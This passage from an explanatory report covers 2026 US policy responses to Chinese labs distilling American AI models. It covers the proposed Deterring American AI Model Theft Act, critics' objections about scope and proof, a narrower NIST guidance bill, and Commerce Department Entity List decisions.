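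Other critics question the moral position of the American companies because those companies trained their own models on other people's writing, often without permission. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, calls the ownership of data in AI systems a fraught question. This objection weakens the claim that model outputs are simply stolen property. It is a weaker argument against penalties for using stolen payment cards and false identities, which is wrong whoever owns the text.

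There is little evidence so far that the pressure is working. Axios reports Kratsios's argument that distilled abilities may not last as detection improves. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who see both chip controls and the crackdown on distillation as a threat to Chinese laboratories. Its most specific forecast is that Moonshot would need 12 months or more between major releases, instead of six, if it lost all its overseas computing. This forecast estimates what chip controls could do and does not isolate the effect of better defences against distillation.

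### Congress and the Commerce Department by December 2026

The main bill on distillation is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), introduced on 15 April. It would give the government 180 days to determine which foreign parties had extracted American models or supplied the accounts. The State Department would publish a list of the extractors, a government committee would vote on adding companies to the Entity List, and the president could choose to freeze assets.

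The bill defines an attack broadly, as any unauthorised extraction that gets round an access control, uses false credentials or breaks terms that forbid training on outputs. A company in Toronto that openly used its own paid account to train a rival chatbot could therefore be put on the same list as a laboratory with 5,000 false accounts. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports proposals to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and to protect open-source development and safety research.

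The same critics want a public summary of the evidence for each accusation. The provisions governing the list set no standard of proof, and they bar the State Department from publishing a provider's confidential information without the provider's permission. A listed company might never learn the details of the accusation. Officials could also infer the purpose of the requests from timing that matches another model's development schedule, which is weak evidence when several laboratories release models every few months.

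Read literally, the bill as introduced requires a vote on the Entity List only for attacks that take place after the first assessment, so the campaigns of 2025 and 2026 would not trigger one. This limit does not apply to the president's power to freeze assets. According to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), the House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill before approving it by 43 votes to 0. The amendments may have changed these details.

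Supporters hoped to attach the distillation bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In June, the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) argued for including a package of AI export measures and cited distillation as one of the threats. In mid-November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the distillation bill. On 8 December, AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reported that the House's defence bill contained those three measures, which restrict exports of chips or chipmaking machines. The article did not list the distillation bill among the measures included.

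*Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a narrower proposal from October, a bill that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards, develop guidance on resisting these campaigns. The guidance would not require a finding against any particular company, so disputes over attribution would not delay it.

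The executive branch had already promised in April to share information with American companies and to "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. The State Department reportedly told its diplomats the same week to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing.

*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that a panel of government departments had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Commerce Department's Entity List. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, even though the officials who judge the evidence had agreed. As of mid-October, according to Zhou, the government had not added any Chinese developer of open models to the list over distillation.

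In November, the department did list an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore and six companies affiliated with the data-centre operator Megaspeed, but because of concerns about chips. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that officials feared the companies would divert advanced hardware to unauthorised users. A significant risk was enough for the listing, and Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the department did not assert that any of the companies had already diverted hardware.
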